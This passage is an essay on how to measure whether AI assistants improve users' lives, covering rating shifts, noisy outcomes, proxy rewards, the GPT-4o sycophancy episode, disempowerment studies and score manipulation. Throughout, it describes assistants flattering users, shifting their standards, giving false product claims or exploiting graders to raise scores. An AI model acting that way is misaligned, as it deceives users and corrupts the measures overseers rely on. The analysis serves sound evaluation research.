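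The then-test is also noisy for one person. If each rating has an error of 1.3 points, as estimated earlier for the single life satisfaction question, and the errors are independent, the difference between two ratings has an error of 1.8 points. Averaging over 400 users reduces this to about 0.1, so the test is much better at showing that an assistant shifts standards in general than at showing what happened to the potter.

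#### Anchoring vignettes

A vignette describes a fictional person, whose life the user rates in September and again in March. If her rating of the same person rises, she has probably become a more generous rater. Vignettes can guard against this shift in ratings of satisfaction, health or freedom. But Benjamin and colleagues report the objection that people may fill in missing details from their own lives, or differ in how much they sympathise with the character.

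Asking people to rate how dark grey circles look avoids that problem but would miss the potter's shift, because a new view of what life can offer people with arthritis doesn't change how dark a circle looks. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use are general, and the circles can help correct only for those.

An assistant could defeat the vignettes by changing only the standard the potter applies to herself. It might persuade her that potters with bad hands are a special case, so that her rating of a fictional accountant stayed at 5. The method in the last row of the table is harder to defeat. Sawatzky and colleagues describe studies in which people write down their best and worst imaginable lives and later place those descriptions on the new scale, beyond its ends if necessary. If the potter puts her old ideal at 12.5, her scale has clearly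 shrunk. But the assistant could still persuade her that the old ideal would never have made her happy, and she would then place it lower.

#### Informants

Other people's reports help protect against distortion when measuring what others can see, such as relatedness, character and how well she manages daily life. They are less useful for private feelings, and in the Estonian study they matched people's own satisfaction ratings only moderately. An assistant could improve her husband's report by encouraging her to hide her bad days from him, which might also leave her lonelier. If he uses the same assistant, it could change his standards along with hers.

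#### Behaviour and the body

A grip meter's reading doesn't depend on what she considers a good life. Physical tests like this can protect the health part of a flourishing profile, and records of what she can actually do can protect a measure of capability. Such tests and records can't so easily replace a rating of happiness because, as Kaiser and Oswald point out, researchers who claim to have found happiness in the brain or blood must first assume that people's reports of happiness mean something.

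Behaviour is also easy to manipulate, as with the trainee's hours in cafés. If developers counted the potter's searches for new treatments as a sign of dissatisfaction, the assistant could stop mentioning new treatments.

#### A survey in other hands

The assistant shouldn't run the survey used to evaluate it. A university or a statistics office could contact the potter on random dates and keep the questions and her answers from both the assistant and its developer, which would see only averages for large groups. The assistant then couldn't distort any kind of self-report by choosing a convenient time to ask, asking repeatedly or recording answers selectively.

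It doesn't protect them from a changed standard, because she would apply the same standard whoever asked, and would tell the university 7.5 as well. Randomly assigning users to assistants with or without a target doesn't solve this either. Benjamin and colleagues point out that random assignment balances differences in scale use only if the treatment doesn't change how people use the scale, and here it might. The independent surveyor should therefore also ask people to describe their best and worst possible lives before the assistant starts work, and later ask them to place those descriptions on the scale again.

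An assistant could still learn what the survey contains if the potter mentioned that a university surveyor had asked about a fictional accountant. The surveyor could write new characters every year, but would then have to make sure they were exactly as well off as the old ones.

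## Whether an assistant can learn from slow and noisy outcomes

Well-being changes slowly, usually by small amounts, and for many reasons at once. An independent surveyor might contact the potter twice a year. If she writes to her assistant 20 times a day, it sends her about 3,650 replies between surveys, and her new answer doesn't show which replies helped. Her hands, her marriage and the price of clay may also have changed.

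There is still a good case for waiting. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes the physician and researcher Eric Topol, who wants large, rigorous and longer trials because brief relief from stress or depression isn't the aim. Such trials are possible, but whether an assistant can learn from them is much less clear.

### How many ratings it takes

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant and compares their average life satisfaction six months later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

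n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. If d is 0.1, which would be about a quarter of a point in the Japanese survey, n is about 1,570. Asking everyone the same question at the start reduces this. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.66, as the Leipzig scores did over six years, adjusting for the starting level multiplies the number by 1 − 0.66² and brings it down to about 890.

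A company with millions of users can easily find that many people, but it still has to wait six months for the result. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At that pace, two newer versions would have come out before the result arrived.

Learning about one person is much harder. Suppose a librarian's mood ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a reminder to stop reading work emails at 8 p.m. would raise them by 0.2 points. To detect that effect, her assistant would need about 880 independent ratings with the reminder and 880 without it. At one rating a day, that would take nearly five years. Six ratings a day would shorten the test to ten months if they were independent, but a bad night can lower all six. With a weekly life satisfaction question that has a random error of 1.3 points, the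 same test would take about 25 years.

Stopping early makes the assistant overconfident. After 35 ratings of each kind, a difference has to be about 0.7 points to count as significant. If the reminder's measured benefit reached significance, it would be at least three and a half times the true benefit.

Big effects are easier to find, and ten weeks of daily ratings would probably be enough to detect a gain of one full point. But the method only works for things that the librarian can switch on and off. She can alternate days with and without the reminder, but she can't test living with her sister that way. Developers can pool data from many people who each made such a decision once, but they would then learn what helps on average, which may not be what helps her.

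Even a trial that detects an effect can come close to missing it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* had 625 participants and found a reduction in loneliness with a p-value of 0.03. With the same uncertainty, an effect about a tenth smaller would not have been statistically significant.

### Six months in the lives of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, provides an example of real data. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 users of its assistant Claude in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with records of how they had used Claude. The survey covered life satisfaction, capability (how able people feel), self-knowledge and relationships.

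How much people used the Claude app had almost no relationship with any of the four, whether use was measured in minutes, days, conversations or how long they had been users. Deliberate use, meaning that people chose to use AI rather than reaching for it out of habit, was more closely related to well-being.

| Measure | Correlation with deliberate use | Change from March to September |
|---|---|---|
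| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | Not significant |
| Relationships | 0.29 | Not significant |
| Capability | 0.21 | Fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | Not significant |

The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in self-knowledge, and either factor could be causing the other. Anthropic suggests that people who know their own minds may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel disconnected may open the app when they could have asked a friend. Some people also give high ratings to everything. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, adjusting for this habit left the first two correlations fairly clear but weakened the other two.

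The fall in capability is small. If the score averages answers to the four statements that Huxiu lists, a fall of this size would result from about one person in three lowering one answer by one step. Among 18- to 24-year-olds the fall was three times as large, at 0.27. The item that fell most was about building new knowledge and skills, so people may have felt that they were learning more slowly than before, which could be true even if they were more skilled than ever.

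These results don't show that Claude caused the decline. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, and it didn't test anyone's skills. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less able. Only 28 per cent of the original group answered twice, and they may differ from those who dropped out. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, although the public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem told Al Jazeera that it would have been fairly easy to use validated ones. Changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the decline, but that doesn't rule out an effect, since one person can learn to program with the same amount of use that leads another to forget how.

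The interviews also cast doubt on felt capability as a feedback signal. Of the 535 people who talked about their skills, 15 per cent described one that had deteriorated, yet they didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests this may be because people count what they can do with AI as their own ability.

### Signals that arrive in time

To train a model, developers need a rating for every response soon after the model gives it. A life satisfaction score collected months later can't provide this, so developers use proxies.

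One proxy is a thumbs-up rating. Another is whether people come back, which companies can record without asking users. The librarian might return every evening because the assistant is useful, or because she has nobody else to talk to. She might also stop returning because it solved her problem. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, the people who talked to the chatbot longest ended up lonelier, though the trial couldn't show why.

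A third proxy is a score from another language model, which can grade a million replies overnight. Developers can also train a preference model on people's choices between pairs of responses and use its predictions as the reward. All of these signals are available within hours, but they are mainly evidence about the conversation rather than about the librarian's life afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

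OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how such proxies can fail together. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

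Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, its term for excessive eagerness to please. OpenAI launched the model based on the evaluations and A/B tests, despite the testers' impressions.

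The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

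The A/B tests also measured whether people liked the model in the short term, so they were not an independent check on the training. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem. The testers relied on judgement that nobody had turned into a score, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of such judgement, even when the metrics look good.

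The company still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests using the two ratings differently. A thumbs-down can prompt someone to review the conversation, but rewarding the model for a thumbs-up encourages it to please users.

### Approval now and regret later

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a less visible kind of harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to adopt value judgements that aren't their own or to act against their values. For example, Claude might agree that a stranger is stalking the user, call a partner toxic after hearing one side, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

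Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, and about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that people had actually adopted a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't their own. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

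People who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it kept giving high ratings. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes users will eventually report what went wrong. Unlike a user who regrets a message, one who still falsely believes they have a stalker has no reason to complain.

These comparisons are limited because people who press the button aren't typical users, the rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Regret appears in the data only if the person returns and mentions it, so the true rate of harm is probably higher.

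Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would make disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 prompts likely to provoke such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick one. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies. That is a better result than users' thumbs ratings alone would suggest, but a training signal that doesn't penalise disempowering replies won't remove them.

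Whether people follow advice is no safer a proxy for their well-being than whether they like it. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whose title reports that people readily follow an AI's personal advice but that the advice doesn't improve their well-being.

### Rating advice after its results

If people judge advice too early, developers could ask them to judge it later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a faster version, in which a model simulates what happens after a conversation and the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

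In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a simulated customer choose between three products, such as televisions. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. The customer buys one product or none, and the researchers score the outcome. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so an £800 television scores 0.75 if the cheapest suitable one was £600.

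Training on ratings given at the end of the conversation steadily raised satisfaction but pushed the real benefit below zero. In one case, the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. Training on ratings given after the evaluator saw how the purchase had turned out raised both satisfaction and benefit, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K. Liang and colleagues also report that human participants made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained this second way.

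The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's sales talk. An ordinary evaluator has to predict whether the television will be good, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. The model that simulates the outcome isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't skew the result in its own favour, though the model may still be wrong about televisions.

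This is an improvement, and it should carry over to advice with a clear result, such as which train to catch. But it is easy to check whether a television has 8K, while the librarian and her sister may disagree for years about whether she was right to move. A simulator would have to predict how her life would go if she moved and if she stayed, and nobody has enough data to check such predictions. Simulated users, which ImpactBench also relies on, are fast and cheap because nobody has to wait for real outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that moving in with a relative usually goes well, the assistant will learn to recommend it.

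Asking the real librarian a year later avoids that mistake but brings back the long wait. It also doesn't help if the assistant has changed her standards or left her with a false belief.

### When an early sign can replace a later one

Medical researchers face a similar delay. They often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that takes the place of a later one, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a valid surrogate, which amounts to

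P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

where T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome. Once we know someone's blood pressure, learning which drug they took should tell us nothing more about their risk of a stroke. The whole effect of the drug has to pass through the surrogate.

A correlation between S and Y isn't enough to make S a reliable surrogate for Y. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a trial published in 1991, two of these drugs did suppress them, but 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs also affected the heart in a way that the surrogate, irregular beats, didn't capture.

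Surrogates can work well when researchers choose them carefully. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several early measurements into one prediction of a later outcome. They could estimate a California job training programme's effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half. The method also assumes that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the new setting as in the data behind the prediction. That assumption was easier to accept here because the people running the programme weren't choosing its methods to raise the prediction.

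Suppose a developer finds that each extra half hour of sleep people get at two weeks raises their life satisfaction at six months by 0.15 points. One version of an assistant tells people to leave their phones in the kitchen, which adds half an hour of sleep. Another persuades them to drop whatever keeps them up late, which adds an hour. Using sleep as a surrogate for life satisfaction, the developer predicts gains of 0.15 and 0.30 points and picks the second version. But one user, a librarian, gave up a choir that rehearses until ten, and losing it lowers her life satisfaction by 0.5 points. Even with the gain from sleep, she ends up 0.2 points worse off.

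Prentice's condition fails here because, among people who sleep equally well, those with the second version are less satisfied. The developer's original data could not have shown this if hardly anyone in them had left a choir to get more sleep. Training searches for any way to raise the surrogate, and the ways it finds may have been too rare to matter when the developer checked the link between sleep and satisfaction.

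Adding choir attendance to the prediction would fix this case but not others like it. A more general safeguard is to keep following a random group of users of each new version for six months, alongside another group on the old version, and compare their actual satisfaction with the prediction. The developer can release the new version in the meantime, but will then learn only after the release if the prediction was wrong.

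### Training against flattery

Developers can also train against behaviour they already believe is harmful, without trying to predict well-being. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes such an attempt. In conversations with about 639,000 users from March and April 2026, the company found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged 9 per cent of these conversations sycophantic, including 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

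Claude gave in 18 per cent of the time when people pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. Anthropic therefore created relationship scenarios in which people criticise Claude's first answer or give a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them by how well they followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

Anthropic tested the result by having newer models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement.

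A language model is a convenient judge because it can give a low rating to a reply that the user loved, but training could exploit its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues reviewed the verdicts of their grader, another Claude model, and found that it sometimes judged identical advice differently only because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained on those verdicts could learn to add the phrase without changing the advice. The phrase might even make people more compliant, as in the French bus-fare experiment.

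Less flattery is probably good for people, but there is still no evidence that it improves their lives. Among the Claude users in the well-being survey, clearly sycophantic replies became much rarer between spring and September. Huxiu reports that they fell from 8 to 1 per cent of conversations for women and from 2.6 to 0.5 per cent for men. Over roughly the same period, none of the four well-being scores rose significantly. The survey could easily have missed a small benefit, or something else may have offset it. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning willing users to a more or a less sycophantic model and following them for a year.

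### Speed, noise and ease of manipulation

The measures of flourishing differ a great deal in how much an assistant could learn from them.

| Measure | How soon it can respond | Noise in one person's score | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | Within minutes | High for one rating, much lower for a week's average | Flattery or distraction |
| Psychological needs | Within days | An error of about 0.4 out of 5 in a change | Doing people's work so that they feel capable |
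| Life satisfaction | Often months | An error of about 1.3 out of 10 in a single answer | Lowering what they hope for |
| Flourishing profile | Depends on the domain | Only two answers per domain | Working on the easiest domain |
| Capability questionnaire | When options change | Four answers per question, so small changes don't register | Reminding people of options they may not have |
| Progress on own goals | By the date they set | Depends heavily on who does the scoring | Suggesting easy goals |

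Affect is the only one of these measures that could give an assistant useful feedback within a week, but it is also the easiest to manipulate. Life satisfaction is harder to change in an evening, but it responds more slowly and is noisier.

Noise also favours manipulation over help. The number of ratings an assistant needs to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a trick that adds one point takes a twenty-fifth as many ratings to detect as real help that adds 0.2. With daily mood ratings, the assistant could learn in about ten weeks that praising the librarian raises her ratings, but it would need nearly five years to learn that the email reminder does. If it tried both and kept whatever it had found to work, it would adopt praise years before the reminder.

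Tests of what people can do without help, such as the trainee solicitor's monthly draft, are a partial exception, because they give a result within weeks and the assistant can't improve it by flattering the person. But no similar test shows whether the librarian was right to keep singing.

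## What changes when one assistant serves millions of people

A target that does no visible harm to any one user can still do damage across a population. If the librarian gives up her choir to get more sleep, the other singers lose an alto, but if her assistant gives the same advice to every amateur singer in the country and a tenth of them take it, some choirs will close, and people who have never used the assistant will have nowhere to sing. ChatGPT already has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

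### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose a billion people use one assistant, and in a given year its advice seriously harms one in 1,000 of them. That is a million people. At one in 10,000 it is 100,000. Anthropic's estimates for severely disempowering conversations fell between these two rates, but they were rates per conversation, and those add up. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year, each with a one-in-10,000 risk, has nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one bad one, so about 95 million of the billion users would have one. (This assumes that everyone runs the same risk. If people who are already struggling run most of it, fewer people are affected, but more often.)

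Human advisers make mistakes too, perhaps more of them, but their mistakes are less alike. Suppose each of the billion people had a separate adviser, and each adviser independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of giving harmful advice in a year. About a million people would be harmed each year, and in 19 years out of 20 the number would be within about 2,000 of that. Now suppose they all rely on one model, with a one-in-1,000 chance each year that an update makes its advice harmful to everyone. In most years nobody would be harmed, but about once in a thousand years a billion people would be. The long-run average is the same, but shared mistakes are harder to correct. If a man's adviser wrongly tells him to cut off his family, a friend with a different adviser will probably talk him out of it. His friends are less likely to do that if the same model has been giving them the same advice.

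A shared error is at least easier to correct than the separate errors of a million human advisers. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. However, this only helps with errors that people notice. The flattery was conspicuous, but users might never complain about an assistant that slightly undervalued choirs.

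Statisticians can calculate how much independent judgement a group of similar advisers provides. If the errors of n advisers have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this for language models that made forecasts. The errors of copies of the same model correlated at 0.68, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, a billion copies would be worth about 1.5. Even a correlation of 0.01 would limit the billion to the equivalent of 100.

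Asking another company's assistant for a second opinion is less useful than it may seem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none.

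Some of that agreement is legitimate, since the models may all have spotted the same weak applicants. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on what one assumes independent models would do. For example, two models might choose the same wrong answer because it is the most tempting one, which people might choose too.

Affect and any score a language model calculates are the measures of flourishing most exposed to shared error. Affect is exposed because flattery works on so many people, and a model's score is exposed because the model grading a conversation may miss the same problems as the assistant. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

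### A hundred million WELLBYs on paper

Given the spread of answers in the Japanese survey, the average life satisfaction of a million users has a standard error of only about 0.002 points. But as with the nurse's mood ratings, averaging doesn't remove bias. Suppose a new version of an assistant raises the average answer by 0.1 points without improving anyone's life. Catching fewer than a third of users in a good mood would be enough to do this. The rise would be more than 40 times the standard error, too large to put down to chance. Over a year, among a billion users, it would count as 100 million WELLBYs, the same as if 100 million people had each become a full point more satisfied.

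Suppose the same version also makes one user in 1,000 worse off by 3 points for the year. Those million people lose 3 million WELLBYs, which lowers the average by 0.003 points, so the developer would still report a gain of 97 million. Even if all of them fell from 10 to 0, the average would drop by just 0.01, a tenth of the spurious rise. If the same fall affected one user in 10,000, the average would drop by 0.001. Averaging across people hides the harm, so changing the questionnaire wouldn't solve this.

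The developer should therefore also count the people whose scores fall sharply. Suppose 5 per cent of users normally report a fall of 3 points or more between two surveys, and the new version causes such a fall in an extra one user in 1,000. A comparison would need about 750,000 people on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. If the increase were one user in 10,000, it would need about 75 million on each. A company with a billion users could run the first comparison and conceivably the second, but a university could run neither without the company's help. For the rarest harms, it would be better to look for a specific event that hardly ever happens otherwise. For example, if hospitals normally admit ten people a year with a particular delusion and then admit sixty, the increase would be clear without such a large survey.

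### Two weeks without AI

An assistant affects some people who don't use it, because it can take over jobs that used to bring people together. The best evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which studied 625 American ChatGPT users in the summer of 2026. All of them used it for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. About 84 per cent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection, so they were mostly not looking for company.

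The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The table compares the two groups' changes, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14, not significant |
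| Time spent working | −0.05, not significant |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 |
| Sense of competence two weeks after | +0.18 |
| Sense of autonomy two weeks after | +0.18 |

The gap between the groups in time spent socialising grew day by day. In the two-week group, about 42 per cent said their social lives had improved, and another 42 per cent reported little or no change. About 8 per cent said they had asked people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among those who used ChatGPT for more hours a day.

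These effects are small, and people knew which group they were in. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80, against $5.71 for the others. More of the two-week group also completed the final survey (86 per cent against 74 per cent), though correcting for dropouts gave similar results. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI when they shouldn't have. The study didn't include people who would refuse to give up AI for $40 a week, who may rely on it most. The later gains in competence and autonomy are harder to explain, because neither had appeared by the end of the two weeks. Participants said they were still using AI less, but the records some of them shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

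The experiment also measured only the people who gave up AI, not the people they turned to. Suppose a retired electrician has six nieces and nephews who used to ring him about fuses and boilers. Each of them now asks an assistant, saves half an hour and barely misses the call, but he loses all six calls. He may be glad of fewer interruptions, but the experiment didn't measure that. An assistant working for a niece's score would count the time she saved but not the effect on him, even though Tay and Diener found that people's lives go better when those around them have their needs met. If he started using an assistant himself, it could raise his score by keeping him company, and he would have one less reason to ring them.

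Displacement mainly affects relatedness and the relationships part of a flourishing profile. Neither emotional state nor broader psychological well-being changed significantly in the experiment, so a developer who tracked only those would have missed the displacement. The usual trials wouldn't measure the effect on the electrician either, because they randomise individual users and he isn't a user. To measure it, developers would have to introduce an assistant in some randomly chosen towns before others and survey every resident.

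### Someone else's pay rise

The electrician's nieces unintentionally left him with less company. People can also lower each other's scores just by doing well. Suppose an assistant coaches hospital porters in negotiating their pay, and a rise makes a porter 0.5 points more satisfied with life. He loses 0.4 points if all his colleagues get the same rise, and a proportionate share of that if only some do.

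| Porters with the assistant | Change for those with it | Change for those without it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | +0.5 | 0 | About 0 |
| Half | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.05 |
| All | +0.1 | – | +0.1 |

If a developer gave the assistant to half the porters and compared the two groups, the difference would be 0.5 points. But 0.2 of that comes from making the other porters less satisfied, and when everyone has the assistant the gain is only 0.1. Multiplying the trial's result by a billion users would give an estimate of 500 million WELLBYs a year, when the actual gain would be 100 million.

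Economists agree that comparisons matter but disagree about how much. At one extreme, research by Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, quoted in *Does how much money your friends and neighbors make reduce your happiness?*, found that in the United States and West Germany other people's income lowered a person's well-being as much as their own income raised it. If so, the last row of the table should be zero. *Relative Income and Subjective Wellbeing* (2018) found that people's life satisfaction falls as the incomes of similar people rise. But Arthur Grimes, who worked on that study, says in Motu's *Keeping up with the neighbours and happiness* that a rise in a country's income per head still raises its average life satisfaction, so comparison cancels only part of the gain.

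Other people's success can even be encouraging. In growing cities, such as those of eastern Europe, people may take a neighbour's rising income as a sign that their own will rise too, which economists call the tunnel effect. *Empathy and Emulation* (Barrington-Leigh and Helliwell, 2008) notes many reasons to expect benefits from prosperous neighbours, although several studies had found large negative effects. The choice of comparison group explains some of the disagreement. Noy and Sin (2020) found that people are happier the higher their income ranks among their peers, and that rank at work matters much more than rank in the neighbourhood.

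What people know about others' incomes affects their well-being, as do the incomes themselves. In 2001 it became easy for anyone in Norway to look up anyone else's income in online tax records. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) estimates that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29 per cent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. Some of the effect, though probably not all, seems to have come from people revising their view of how their income ranked.

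Like the engineer's assistant, the porters' assistant could change these comparisons by giving each porter the impression that he earns more than most. This would raise everyone's score at once, which real pay rises might not. Developers could detect it by asking a representative sample of users what percentage of people in the country earn less than they do, and comparing the answers with where their incomes actually place them. If the average answer rises from 50 to 58 while users' true average position stays at 50, the assistant has probably been flattering them about money.

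Comparison affects life satisfaction most, particularly when researchers measure it with the ladder, which makes people think about wealth and rank. It can also affect capabilities, because only one porter can become head porter. It affects physical health much less, since one porter's knee doesn't get worse when another's gets better. To measure the overall effect on satisfaction, developers could give the assistant to different shares of porters at different hospitals, then compare how satisfied all the porters are, including those without it.

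### When the score becomes a report card

The three problems so far can arise even if everyone wants an honest score. Once voters, regulators or investors judge an institution by a well-being score, the institution has a reason to manage the score.

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, argue that even an accurate national happiness index stops being trustworthy as soon as a government makes it an official goal. Citizens can answer strategically, so a left-wing voter under a right-wing government may say she is less happy than she is. The government can distort the index much more, since it can leave out prisoners, try harder to reach people who are likely to be happy, discard low answers as insincere, or switch to a more flattering index. Governments already manipulate debt and unemployment figures, and happiness is easier to manipulate because nobody can check an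 answer against an observable fact.

This argument is theoretical, but there are real cases. In 2008 the statistics bureau of Jiangsu province in China surveyed public well-being by telephone. BBC News' *China town given survey answers* (2008), citing a Nanjing newspaper, reports that about 20 days beforehand, officials in the town of Shiqiao gave residents 16 questions with answers. The answer given for happiness on a 100-point scale was "Between 90 and 100". Residents said they had heard of a 2,000-yuan prize for anyone who was called and gave the standard answers. Schools reportedly closed for the day so that pupils could help their parents, and many people in a poorer part of town complained that their phones had stopped working. The survey found satisfaction of over 96 per cent. A local official said the answers were for educational purposes and denied knowing of any prizes. China Digital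 Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate “Well-off Society” Survey Results* translates a similar answer sheet from Gaochun, a nearby county.

Respondents sometimes have their own reasons to help inflate a score. Scores in Britain's National Student Survey feed into university league tables. In 2008, a psychology lecturer at Kingston University told students to inflate the marks they gave because employers would think less of their degrees if Kingston came bottom (Newman, *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options*, 2008). In Kingston's *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint* (2008), the vice-chancellor expressed regret and called it an isolated incident. But Wonkhe's *“Pressuring” students on NSS* describes documents showing that several institutions had tried to persuade students to give high scores.

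An AI company that had to publish its users' well-being would face similar temptations, and it could inflate the figure without handing out any answers. Suppose 95 of every 100 users rate their lives at 7, and the other five, who rate theirs at 4, stop using the assistant. The average for all 100 is 6.85, but the company can report 7.0 if it surveys only current users. That rise of 0.15 is bigger than the spurious 0.1 that was worth 100 million WELLBYs. Users could also distort the figures, since someone who is fond of an assistant and fears that a regulator will withdraw it has good reason to answer 10.

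All self-reports are vulnerable to this, including people's ratings of their own capabilities. Tests and official records are harder to fake, but a company can still choose which ones to publish. Frey and Gallus recommend using many indicators, because a government will find it hard to manipulate them all and observers can look for those that don't fit. This works only if somebody fixes the list in advance. Otherwise, a company with forty indicators can advertise the best three. *Happiness and public policies fundamental issues* (2022) adds that constitutional rules can reduce political distortion of a happiness index but can't eliminate it. For a personal AI, the equivalent would be rules that the company can't change after seeing the results, covering who counts as a user, when to survey them and what to ask.

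An outside body could survey a random sample of everyone who had an account at the start of the year, including those who have left. If the company's own figure rose by 0.3 points while the outside figure stayed flat, the first thing to check would be who had dropped out of the company's sample.
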